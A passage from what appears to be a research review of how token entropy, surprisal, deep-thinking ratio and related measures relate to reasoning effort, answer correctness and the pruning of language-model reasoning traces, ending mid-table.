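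*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a learned gate gives more steps to tokens that are hard to predict. The model has a separate gate for each of up to four steps, and a token stops for good once a gate's value falls below 0.0001. No rule ties the gate to the confidence of the prediction. In a model with 410 million parameters, tokens that went on to step 4 had the highest average surprisal, about 2.5 (presumably in nats), and those that stopped at step 2 had the lowest, about 1.0. Tokens that stopped at step 1 had a higher average than those that stopped at step 2, so the number of steps does not simply rise with difficulty. With total computation held equal, choosing which tokens to stop with the learned gates gave a lower loss than using fixed schedules.

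This result is about surprisal, though, which can differ widely from entropy on human text. The gates also saved only about 5 to 8 percent of the computation in most of the tests, so the amount each token received varied little.

### Giving each step a fixed share of tokens

In *Mixture-of-Recursions*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) set the total computation in advance. In the three-step version, every token goes through the first step. A router then scores the tokens from their internal states. The top two thirds continue to the second step, and half of those continue to the third. During generation, the model can't compare a token with later ones because they don't exist yet, so an additional loss trains the router to score tokens that should continue close to 1 and the rest close to 0.

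A token's number of steps therefore depends mostly on its rank. In training, a third of the tokens get all three steps whether the text is easy or hard, so giving one token more steps means giving another fewer. In an alternative version, the router assigns each token a number of steps at the start, and a balancing term in training pushes the three groups towards equal size. With three steps and the same training budget, this version averaged 40.0 percent accuracy across several tests, compared with 42.6 percent for the version that selects tokens at each step.

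Bae and colleagues say that the number of steps closely follows how important a token's meaning is, but they support this with a single passage, which only partly fits the claim. "People", "Drugs" and part of "defensively confident" went through three steps. Function words such as "and" went through two, as did a dash and a line break, while words of moderate importance usually went through only one. Bae and colleagues do not report the entropy of any of these tokens.

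## Does more measured effort go with harder problems and right answers?

If a measure captures effort, it should be higher on harder problems. Its relationship to correctness is less clear. More effort might help a model answer correctly, but models also fail hard problems more often, so a measure that rises with difficulty can be higher for wrong answers. Researchers have reported both positive and negative correlations with correctness, partly because some compared answers to different questions while others compared several answers to the same question.

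### Harder problems

Answer length is often the best indicator of problem difficulty. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) compared several signals on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Among problems the models answered correctly, difficulty had a correlation of 0.535 with solution length, 0.437 with semantic entropy and 0.142 with average token entropy. Among problems they got wrong, the correlation with length was only 0.211, and the correlation with token entropy remained weak at 0.164.

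Reasoning models also tend to write longer traces for problems that take people longer. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the number of tokens GPT-OSS-20B wrote for each of 160 problems correlated with human response times, at 0.34 for the low reasoning level and 0.30 for the high level. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30 on visual puzzles for five reasoning models, but −0.05 for DeepSeek-V3, a general model. A longer trace means more nominal computation on the problem.

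MTD is an average per token, so longer solutions don't score higher just because they are longer. Herrmann and colleagues calculated it for MiMo on the solutions supplied with MATH, a dataset that grades problems from level 1 to level 5. MTD tended to rise with difficulty (r = 0.179), while the loss tended to fall (r = −0.249). On harder problems, MiMo's predictions differed more from those of the shallow head, even though it predicted the solutions' tokens better on average.

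The mix of tokens could explain part of the fall in loss. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that five reasoning models were more certain on average about digits, mathematical symbols and formatting than about words. If solutions to harder problems contain more algebra, that could lower their average loss.

A correlation of 0.179 accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in difficulty. When MiMo wrote its own solutions, the correlation between MTD and difficulty was 0.199 after controlling for loss. For Mistral, it was 0.04 to 0.05, depending on the size of the head.

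### How easy questions can produce a correlation

Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and we calculate the deep-thinking ratio (DTR) of each answer. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Right answers | DTR of right answers | Wrong answers | DTR of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 20% | 1 | 22% |
| Hard | 1 | 10% | 9 | 12% |

Across the two questions, a higher DTR goes with higher accuracy, but within each question, the right answers have a lower DTR than the wrong ones. Someone who chose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question by picking the one with the higher DTR would always pick the wrong one.

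A common score for such predictions is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance. If we pool all 20 answers, the AUROC is 0.81, but it is 0 within each question. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the pooled value as a weighted average:

AUROC(pooled) = λ · AUROC(within) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between)

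Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, λ is 0.18 (18 of 100 pairs). The other 82 pairs have a between-question AUROC of 0.99, which gives 0.18 × 0 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81.

With more questions, λ, the share of pairs that come from the same question, becomes very small. In the data of Zhou and colleagues, 99 percent of pairs on average came from different questions. For one of their measures of certainty, the AUROC was 0.583 for pairs from the same question and 0.801 for pairs from different questions. The pooled value was 0.799, so it barely reflects the weaker same-question result.

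A predictor can reach a high pooled AUROC without looking at the answer. Bulut took 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was right from the success rate of the model's *other* attempts at the same problem. For most problems there was only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range that researchers have reported for predictions from a model's internal states.

### The deep-thinking ratio and accuracy

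Chen and colleagues tested DTR on eight model variants and four benchmarks. The variants were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three reasoning levels each, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. The benchmarks were AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA-Diamond, and HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, the researchers sorted the answers by DTR into five bins of equal size and correlated the bins' accuracy with their DTR. They did the same with other measures.

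| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| DTR | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Length, reversed | 0.594 | 3 |
| Average entropy, reversed | 0.571 | 4 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 | 5 |

"Reversed" means that a positive correlation associates shorter answers or lower entropy with higher accuracy. DTR has the highest average correlation, but not by much. It beat self-certainty in only 20 of the 32 combinations, and reversed length in the same number. Longer answers were more accurate only for GPT-OSS-120B at its low reasoning level, on three of the four benchmarks.

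Chen and colleagues describe no adjustment for which question an answer belongs to, so the bins apparently mix answers to different questions. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and each model gives 750 answers, 25 for each question, with 150 in each bin. The top bin could therefore contain only the answers to six easy questions. If easy questions produce the correlation, DTR must be higher on easier problems, the opposite of what we would expect from a measure of effort. Chen and colleagues do not report how DTR varies with difficulty within a benchmark, so we can't tell whether this is the case.

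Binning also makes correlations look stronger because it averages out differences between individual answers. In the invented example, DTR and correctness correlate at 0.71 across the 20 single answers. After the answers are sorted into five bins of four, average DTR and accuracy correlate at 0.93. With only five points, large correlations also often arise by chance. A single set of five points would need a correlation above 0.88 to reach the usual 5 percent significance level, and 12 of the 32 DTR values exceed that. Chen and colleagues averaged their results over 30 random seeds, which makes them steadier than single runs but still pools different questions.

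Confidence could also explain part of the correlation. As the section on layers showed, DTR tends to be higher when the final predictions are confident, and confident answers were more accurate in this study. The comparison does not show whether DTR would still predict accuracy among equally confident answers.

### Choosing among answers to one question

Think@n, a method from the same study, is a better test because it compares answers to the same question. The model starts 48 answers, and the method ranks them by the DTR of their first 50 tokens. The model then finishes only the top half, and the most common answer wins. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of this vote, of a vote over all 48 answers, and of votes over halves selected by other measures. GPT-OSS used its medium reasoning level.

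| Model and benchmark | All 48 | Highest DTR | Highest self-certainty | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-OSS-120B** | | | | | |
| AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 86.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| **Qwen3-4B-Thinking** | | | | | |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | 85.3 |
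| AIME 2024 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 67.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 66.7 |

Think@n matched or beat the full vote every time and used about half as many tokens. Most of that reduction comes from finishing only half the answers, so any rule that chooses which half to finish from a short prefix would achieve it. The comparison doesn't include a vote over a random half of the answers, which might have done nearly as well as the full vote.

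The size of Think@n's gain on AIME 2025 is uncertain. Chen and colleagues report that the full vote scored 92.7 percent in their main comparison but 90.0 percent in a comparison of prefix lengths, with the same number of tokens both times. Think@n scored 94.7 percent in both, so it gained either 2.0 or 4.7 points on a test where one question is worth 3.3 points.

They chose the 50-token prefix because it did best on AIME 2025, which slightly favours the method on that benchmark. Accuracy was 92.0 percent with 100 tokens, 92.7 percent with 500, and 94.0 percent with the whole answer. Fifty tokens are less than 1 percent of an average answer here. At a DTR of 14 to 19 percent, they contain about 7 to 10 deep-thinking tokens, so the ranking can depend on two or three of them.

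Other early signals have done badly at telling right answers from wrong ones to the same question. Bulut reconstructed a published test that predicts success from a model's internal states after the first four tokens of an answer. On a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published result. When he compared attempts at the same problem, using 22 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, the AUROC was 0.496, which is about chance. After four tokens, the states apparently contained information about the problem but almost none about whether the attempt would succeed. Bulut did not test DTR, but his result is a reason to replicate Think@n with a random half of the answers for comparison.

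### MTD and PHi loss point in opposite directions

Herrmann and colleagues avoided pooling when they tested MTD. MiMo solved each MATH problem ten times, and they formed random pairs of one right and one wrong solution to the same problem. The solution with the lower average MTD was the right one in 67.1 percent of pairs, and the one with the lower loss was right in 73.3 percent. When the same solution was lower on both, it was right in 80.4 percent. (One caption in the paper describes correct solutions as having higher MTD, which contradicts the text and these comparisons.)

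If all three figures come from the same set of pairs, the two measures agreed on about two thirds of them, and the solution with the lower loss was right in about 59 percent of the rest. MTD therefore adds some information to the loss but is less accurate than it. The results were similar on GSM8K, at 66.0, 72.2 and 75.5 percent. Mistral's results were weaker, at 57 to 58 percent for MTD and 59.1 percent for loss on MATH.

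Loss is a real example of a link that reverses depending on what is compared. Harder problems tended to have lower loss, but among solutions to the same problem, the correct ones tended to have lower loss.

In earlier work, Herrmann and colleagues found that PHi loss increased with the complexity of mathematical problems. It also predicted whether a model's own reasoning was correct, especially on difficult problems. In that work, however, correct solutions had higher PHi loss than incorrect ones.

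| Measure | Models | Comparison | Right answers tend to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTR | Eight reasoning variants | Apparently across questions | Higher values |
| MTD | MiMo, Mistral | Within questions | Lower values |
| PHi loss | Llama with 3 billion parameters | Within questions | Higher values |

Pooling may explain why DTR and MTD disagree, but it can't explain the difference between MTD and PHi loss, because both of those studies paired solutions to the same problem. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the models differ in that some tend to oversimplify and would do better when they compute more, while others overcomplicate and would do better with a simpler solution. This is plausible, but they have not tested it.

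The measures also differ in how much they reflect new information that a token brings into the text. PHi loss includes this information even if the model does little computation with it, so a solution that uses more of the relevant facts from the problem could have higher PHi loss and be more likely to be right. MTD filters out much of this information by giving the head the newest token.

DTR and MTD can respond differently to confidence. Suppose the model and the head favour the same token at the end of both a right and a wrong solution, but in the wrong one the model is less confident while the head is still confident. The wrong solution then has higher MTD, but its DTR can be lower because the less confident prediction can settle in an earlier layer. The two measures would disagree even if the model did the same amount of work in both cases.

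The studies also used different controls. Herrmann and colleagues held loss constant in some of their tests of difficulty, but not when they compared pairs by MTD alone. Chen and colleagues did not hold confidence constant. A study could separate most of these explanations by calculating all three measures on the same answers from one model and comparing answers of similar confidence within each question.

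### Does the entropy of a trace predict a right answer?

Zhou and colleagues tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. They averaged four measures of certainty over each complete answer. The first column below gives the AUROC for answers to the same question. The second gives the probability that, when a model's accuracy differs between two questions, its average certainty is higher on the question it answers more accurately. Chance is 0.5 in both columns.

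| Measure of certainty | Same question | Different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap between the 1st and 20th most likely tokens | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Entropy, reversed | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the most likely token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

All four measures were better for predicting which questions a model could answer than for predicting which of its answers to a given question were right. Among answers to the same question, entropy was at chance in four of the five models, with values from 0.482 to 0.510. Its average is above chance mainly because it reached 0.666 for Gemma 4-E4B. Part of the measures' better performance across questions comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Without those questions, the score gap's result across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666.

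Uncertainty among the leading candidates affects entropy more than it affects self-certainty or the score gap. The difference between the measures suggests that this uncertainty is only weakly related to whether an answer is right.

*REWIND* (2026) found a much stronger relationship on MATH-500. For 88 percent of the questions with both right and wrong answers, the wrong answers had higher average entropy. Averaging makes such a difference easier to detect than comparing two single answers. For example, if both groups' entropies followed a bell curve and the wrong answers' were half a standard deviation higher, the wrong answers would have the higher average 87 percent of the time with ten answers in each group, but only 64 percent of the time with one in each. Across individual answers in the dataset, entropy distinguished wrong from right with an AUROC of 0.746, though differences between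 questions may have contributed to this.

The paired result is still evidence that entropy can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, and MiMo's loss results on MATH agree with it. The conflict with Zhou and colleagues may therefore come from differences in the models and benchmarks, since AIME and GPQA are harder than most of MATH. *ERR+* (2026) reports that entropy falls more sharply during correct traces, but it pools traces across questions, so difficulty could explain part of this.

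Entropy early in a response has not clearly improved predictions of success either. Bulut first predicted success from the model's identity and features of the problem, such as topic and difficulty level. Adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy and surprisal, raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a difference that could easily be chance (confidence interval −0.054 to 0.167). The test was small and covered two models, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

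Zhou and colleagues found that the information distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question was concentrated near the end of a trace, while the first thousand tokens were enough to rank questions by difficulty. They used the early tokens to decide how many answers to sample and the last 500 to weight the votes. Compared with a simple vote over 256 answers, this raised accuracy from 78.71 to 79.54 percent with 82 percent fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens came entirely from sampling fewer answers, though the hardest questions still received more answers on average than the easiest. Weighting the votes added about 1.1 points on average and helped four of the five models.

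### Entropy at the answer

If the useful information comes late, researchers could ignore the trace and measure uncertainty where the answer begins. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) describes a way to do this at any point in a trace, by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning and calculating the entropy of the next token. As the reasoning continued, this entropy levelled off at about the point where accuracy stopped improving. Entropy inside the trace was much noisier and had no clear relationship with accuracy. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* cites this result as a reason to doubt that trace entropy is informative.

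Entropy that has levelled off is a reason to stop, but it doesn't show that the answer is right, because entropy can settle just as low on a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues measured the score gap only over the tokens of the final answer, the AUROC within questions was 0.633, which was the best average for any part of the response but still a weak guide to correctness. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found no signal of correctness in the margin at the answer token when small models without reasoning training answered hard science questions.

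Another approach, which takes more computation, is to measure uncertainty about the whole answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) tracks the entropy of the possible final answers as a trace grows. On GSM8K, this separated correct traces from wrong ones well before the answer appeared, but only in some models. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* also describes a test by Iwase and colleagues, who cut off reasoning models' traces and had the models continue from there. Correct traces led back to the same answer more often than wrong ones. The within-problem AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, above chance in every case.

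## What is lost when low-entropy or high-entropy tokens are removed?

Trace entropy only weakly predicts whether an answer is right, but it might still show which parts of a trace the answer depends on. Researchers test this by pruning. They let a model write a trace, delete part of it, and have the model answer the problem using the rest. If accuracy does not drop, the model did not need to read the deleted text. The practical aim is usually to shorten traces so that they take less compute to process.

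Suppose a trace reads "Let's see. 42 + 20 = 62. 62 - 15 = 47." Deleting "Let's see" should do no harm. Neither should deleting "42 + 20 = 62", even though it contains the addition, because the last sentence repeats the 62 and gives the answer. A pruning result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy with the full trace, with no trace, and with the same amount of text deleted at random. Without the random deletion, a good result could mean that the rule found unneeded text, or only that the trace had so much of it that deleting at random would have worked as well.

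### Low-entropy steps as redundant

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, proposed deleting the steps with the lowest entropy. They split a trace into steps at blank lines and add up the token entropies in each step. Their argument rests on a bound:

I(S; A | other steps) ≤ H(S | earlier steps)

As with a single token, the information step S adds about the answer A can't exceed the step's entropy, so a step the model was certain to write adds none.

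The bound is correct, but it leaves out computation. A good model predicts with certainty that "62" follows "42 + 20 =", so the "62" adds no information, but a model that reads the trace without it has to redo the addition. The bound is also loose for long steps. Li and colleagues suggest using a step's average token entropy instead of the total, but a 100-token step that averages 0.1 bits per token still totals 10 bits, as much as an AIME answer can contain.

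In the main comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted 50 problems, and a placeholder replaced each deleted reasoning step. Deleting the 80 percent of steps with the lowest entropy left accuracy unchanged at 74 percent. Random deletion began to lower accuracy once about 40 percent of steps were gone. Deleting high-entropy steps lowered it immediately, and beyond 40 percent the model did worse than with no reasoning trace.

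The random control removed the same number of steps but about twice as much text. The 80 percent of steps with the lowest entropy contained only about 40 percent of the tokens, while a random 80 percent would contain about 80 percent. Removing 40 percent of the tokens at random would mean deleting about 40 percent of the steps, which is roughly where random deletion began to hurt performance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that choosing steps by entropy works better than choosing them at random when the same amount of text is removed.

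Some losses on standard tests were also larger than one would expect if the pruned text were redundant. On AIME 2024, the seven-billion-parameter model fell from 63.3 to 56.7 percent, and a 14-billion-parameter model lost 6.9 points on each of AIME 2024 and 2025. Each of these losses amounts to about two questions. Qwen3-8B gained two points on one of the two tests and lost one point on the other. On GSM8K, pruning shortened the seven-billion-parameter model's average trace only from 298 to 294 tokens, so its stable accuracy there is almost no evidence that the pruned text was redundant.

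Li and colleagues also report accuracy without any trace for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model. On GSM8K it was 93.9 percent, compared with 94.1 with the full trace, so no pruning rule could have lowered accuracy much. On AIME 2024 it was 62.1 percent without a trace, 74.1 with the pruned trace and 79.1 with the full one. The pruned trace kept about 70 percent of the full trace's accuracy gain with less than half the tokens. Since the model solves 62 percent of AIME problems without a trace, it is probably still working through them in the text of its answer, where it could also redo steps deleted from a pruned trace.

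### High-entropy tokens as noise

Huang, Lu and Zhang (2025), in *PEAR*, made the opposite claim about single tokens. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B solve problems from four mathematics tests, then kept only the lowest-entropy tokens and fed them back to the models. Accuracy stayed level or improved when they kept 80 or 60 percent, and dropped sharply at 40 percent. They concluded that high-entropy tokens mainly drive excessive exploration, and that removing them reduces noise in the reasoning. They did not compare this with deleting tokens at random.

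The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because both found that low-entropy tokens are hard to do without. They disagree mainly about low-entropy steps. When Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-entropy tokens instead of whole steps, accuracy fell clearly once 20 percent of the tokens were gone. Li and colleagues think that deleting single tokens breaks up important steps until the model can't use them.

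The finding that high-entropy tokens can be removed harmlessly is also consistent with the evidence that some of them are forks. Deleting a forking token from a finished trace leaves the later tokens, which follow from the choice made at the fork. Suppose a model is about equally likely to use algebra or a diagram, writes "algebra", and then fills a page with equations. A reader can still tell from the equations which method the model used if the word "algebra" is deleted.

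Both teams went on to train models to write shorter traces. Li and colleagues taught a model to skip low-entropy steps. Huang and colleagues lowered the reward for a correct answer by

max(0, average entropy of the trace − α · average entropy of the final answer)

where α sets how much uncertainty in the final answer offsets uncertainty in the trace. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, the untrained model averaged 81.1 percent with 8,614 tokens per problem. Learning to skip low-entropy steps gave 81.9 percent with 5,937 tokens, and the entropy penalty gave 80.5 percent with 3,498. Two methods that start from opposite views of which text is expendable both shortened the traces at little cost, so a successful compression method is poor evidence for the theory behind it.

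### Random deletion as a control

In *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested both claims against random deletion at equal length. They used six models from the GPT-OSS, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families on AIME 2024 to 2026, MATH-500, ZebraLogic logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond science questions. Each model wrote up to eight reasoning traces per question. They kept between 1 and 90 percent of the tokens in each trace, choosing whole sentences by average entropy or at random. They then appended "Therefore, the answer is" and allowed at most 64 more tokens, which left the model little room to redo the deleted reasoning.

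When at least half of the trace was deleted on AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-20B retained 78 to 90 percent of its full-trace accuracy if the sentences kept were random, 40 to 79 percent if they were the lowest-entropy ones, and 60 to 89 percent if they were the highest-entropy ones. The table shows roughly what percentage of full-trace accuracy remains for all six models, averaged over the whole range of lengths.

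| Model | AIME 2025: random | Low entropy kept | High entropy kept | ZebraLogic: random | Low entropy kept | High entropy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 93.0 | 92.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.2 | 94.3 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 90.8 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 77.7 | 77.6 | 69.5 | 93.6 | 92.0 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 91.4 | 79.0 | 85.8 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.2 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 87.6 | 85.0 | 82.4 |
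| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.2 | 80.9 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 86.1 |

Neither entropy rule reliably beat random selection. The exceptions, such as the low-entropy sentences of Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, are small and don't recur across models.

Random selection probably does well because long traces are repetitive. If a trace states a key result in five separate sentences, a random fifth of the trace's sentences has a 67 percent chance of including at least one. An entropy rule is more likely to keep all five or none, since sentences that say the same thing may well have similar entropy.

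*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested pruned traces as training material for other models. It reports similar accuracy whether the steps to delete were chosen by entropy, surprisal or a trained importance scorer, and takes this as a sign that all three methods find the same essential steps. Given how well random sentences do, it may also be that the choice of steps doesn't matter much.

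### Why digits make low entropy look valuable

Selecting single tokens for low entropy seemed to help only in mathematics. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B retained about 49 percent of its accuracy on average with random tokens and about 82 percent with the lowest-entropy ones. The other Qwen3 model and Gemma 4-E4B showed similar gains on AIME, while the GPT-OSS models showed no gain or did worse. On the logic puzzles and science questions, the difference was small for every model.

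Candussio and colleagues suspected that digits explained the advantage of keeping low-entropy tokens in mathematical traces. Digits have low entropy in these traces and carry much of their content, so a rule that keeps low-entropy tokens keeps the numbers, whether or not entropy is related to importance. The advantage disappears in logic puzzles about who lives in which house, where the important words are not numbers.

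Other work supports the importance of stored numbers. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, studied multiplication of long numbers and dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the results of smaller problems. Models did about as well with only the tokens that store intermediate results as with the full trace. When the researchers changed some of these values at random, the later steps and the final answer changed accordingly. In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, pruning by token entropy or surprisal deleted numbers and operators, and accuracy collapsed, especially in mathematics.

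Candussio and colleagues tested whether digits explain the low-entropy rule's performance by adding two rules, one that keeps only tokens containing digits and one that keeps low-entropy tokens without digits. With text alone, both did much worse than the low-entropy rule, which suggests that digits are not the full explanation. In one example, GPT-OSS-20B had to find the smallest positive cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers. Given the 10 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy, a jumble of digits, plus signs and slashes, it correctly answered 27. Given only the digits, it answered 729, even though "27" appeared in the string several times. It gave the same wrong answer when given the low-entropy tokens without digits.

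### Restoring the original activations

A bare string of digits fails partly because the model has to process the pruned trace afresh, without the context that was removed. When the model first generated a 62, the vectors at that position could draw on all the earlier text, including what the 62 referred to.

Candussio and colleagues separated the two by patching. They ran the model over the full trace, saved the residual stream at every layer, and then gave the model the same pruned trace as before, with the saved vectors inserted at the remaining positions. The table gives the smallest percentage of tokens with which the models retained at least 90 percent of their accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over the six models.

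| Tokens kept | Text only | With original activations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73 | 32 |
| Lowest entropy | 47 | 22 |
| Highest entropy | 93 | 78 |
| Digits only | Not reached | 9 |
| Lowest entropy, without digits | Not reached | 70 |

Digits went from useless to the most efficient choice, and low-entropy tokens without digits did worse than random ones. This is good evidence that the advantage of low-entropy tokens on AIME comes from the digits. The role of digits is less clear on other benchmarks. On MATH-500, where answers can be expressions as well as whole numbers, patched digits beat random tokens in only three of the six models. On ZebraLogic, patched digits did worse than random tokens in all six.

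Candussio and colleagues conclude that the information a model needs is spread over the trace rather than concentrated in a few tokens that a simple rule could find. The result for random tokens supports this, since a random third of the positions was nearly enough. The result for digits fits less well, because 9 percent of the tokens were enough and a very simple rule found them. However, the final answer usually appears before the last few positions in a trace, so the vectors saved at those positions may already contain it. The patched model could then succeed by reading the answer from one or two positions, without using the intermediate results at the others.

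They also checked the claim that removing high-entropy tokens improves accuracy. With text alone, keeping only the lowest-entropy tokens gave higher accuracy than the full trace in 2.5 percent of the combinations of model, test and length, and none of these gains was statistically clear.

### Copying the answer

Copying is a problem for text-only pruning too. Many traces state the answer in words before giving it formally, so a model can copy it from a sentence like "so the total is 24" without using the rest. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured this effect in a related test that corrupts steps instead of deleting them. Corrupting the last third of GSM8K solutions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. With only the sentence that states the answer removed, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points. Most of the original drop therefore came from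 corrupting the stated answer rather than the reasoning around it.

Garcia also gave models correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Several models with about seven billion parameters repeated the wrong answer, so their accuracy fell to zero or close to it. Qwen2.5-32B repeated it only about 1 percent of the time, so copying seems to be mainly a problem in smaller models.

Papamichalis and Ruane found the same problem in pruning, including in an earlier version of their own conclusions. They tested two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one tuned to follow instructions. Each model wrote a trace, and the researchers deleted the formal answer and used different rules to choose which of the remaining tokens to keep. One rule kept the tokens with the highest surprisal. Another kept those with the highest *content surprisal*, which ignores connectives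 and formatting and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1, as in their decomposition of entropy. If a model gives "12" a probability of 0.4, other content 0.1 and connectives 0.5, the surprisal of "12" is 1.32 bits, but its content surprisal is 0.32 bits. Scores based on entropy gave nearly the same accuracy as those based on surprisal.

They then repeated the test after deleting the last sentence of the trace and every restatement of the correct answer. The table shows accuracy in percent with half the tokens kept, before and after these deletions.

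| Tokens kept | Distilled model, GSM8K | Distilled model, MATH-500 | Instruction-tuned model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal | 20.2 → 8.3 | 15.9 → 9.5 | 25.8 → 6.9 |
| Highest content surprisal | 52.0 → 12.0 | 25.3 → 10.5 | 39.7 → 14.8 |
| Random tokens | 38.7 → 12.4 | 21.1 → 8.2 | 17.8 → 12.2 |
| Random unbroken block | 61.6 → 40.5 | 28.0 → 15.5 | 33.8 → 24.2 |
| Last half | 75.1 → 39.1 | 34.4 → 19.9 | 67.7 → 48.5 |
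| Whole trace | 75.5 → 41.2 | 34.2 → 19.9 | 68.8 → 49.5 |

Before stripping, content surprisal clearly outperformed raw surprisal, where a quarter to a third of the budget went to connectives and formatting. Neither excluding connectives nor rescaling the score was enough alone. For the distilled model on GSM8K, excluding connectives alone gave 25.5 percent and rescaling alone gave 25.1 percent, compared with 52.0 percent for both together.

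The last half of the trace did better still and almost matched the whole, but some of that accuracy probably came from copying the answer, which usually appears near the end. In the distilled model's GSM8K traces, the last quarter contained the correct answer 79 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for a random quarter of the tokens and 15 percent for the first quarter. Removing restatements of the answer lowered accuracy with the whole trace by between a quarter and a half. This is a rough estimate of the copying, because the removal misses paraphrased answers and also deletes some real work in the final step.

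After stripping, no rule that scored single tokens beat a random unbroken block in any test. For the distilled model on GSM8K, selecting tokens by content surprisal was no better than selecting them at random when half were kept, but it was still clearly better when three quarters were kept. An unbroken block probably does well because the model can read it as ordinary text. For the instruction-tuned model, keeping the end of the trace was still much better than keeping a random block, so its late steps seem to contain something useful besides the answer.

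These models are small, and Garcia's results suggest that larger ones copy less. But Papamichalis and Ruane note that none of the compression studies they cite, including those by Li and colleagues and by Candussio and colleagues, removes restated answers. Some of the accuracy that remained after pruning in those studies may therefore come from copying.

*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) describes three newer ways to score tokens. One uses the size of gradients, one repeatedly deletes tokens and checks which deletions preserve the text's likelihood, and the paper's own method combines two measures from the residual stream. Repeated deletion comes closest to measuring what a token contributes to the output, but the question for all three is still whether they beat a random block once the answer is removed.

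### Reading a trace and writing one

Pruning tests what a model needs to read in a finished trace, not what it needed to compute while writing the trace. In the example at the start of this section, a reader can skip "42 + 20 = 62" because the next sentence contains the result, but the model may have been able to write that sentence only because it had already done the addition.

Garcia's results show that models can treat text very differently when reading it than when writing it. Garcia checked models during generation and found that they had settled on their final answer early in fewer than 5 percent of cases, so they did seem to be working it out as they wrote. When given the same kind of text as a prompt, smaller models mostly followed the answer it stated.

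The patching results support the same conclusion. With text alone, the models needed 73 percent of the tokens, chosen at random, to retain most of their accuracy. When the remaining tokens kept their original activations, 32 percent was enough. The deleted text still contributed in that case, because the model had processed it when computing those activations. A test that deletes text and recomputes everything from the remainder loses the results of that processing.

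A better test of whether a step was necessary is to stop the model from writing it. Li and colleagues came close to this by training a model to skip low-entropy steps. On AIME 2024, its traces shrank from 15,843 to 6,839 tokens, while accuracy fell from 63.3 to 57.1 percent. Most of the text was therefore avoidable, at least for a model trained to do without it. But training may also have taught the model to do more computation at the tokens it still writes, including the placeholders for skipped steps, each of which gives it another full pass through the network.

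## Can these measures show that a model is reasoning?

A model may do useful work even at a placeholder token, so it is risky to infer what the model was doing at a given point from the token there or its entropy. Saying that a model "was reasoning" at some point in a trace combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The output was uncertain | High entropy of the full next-token distribution at a stated temperature | Low entropy, or an even split between synonyms if the claim is about content |
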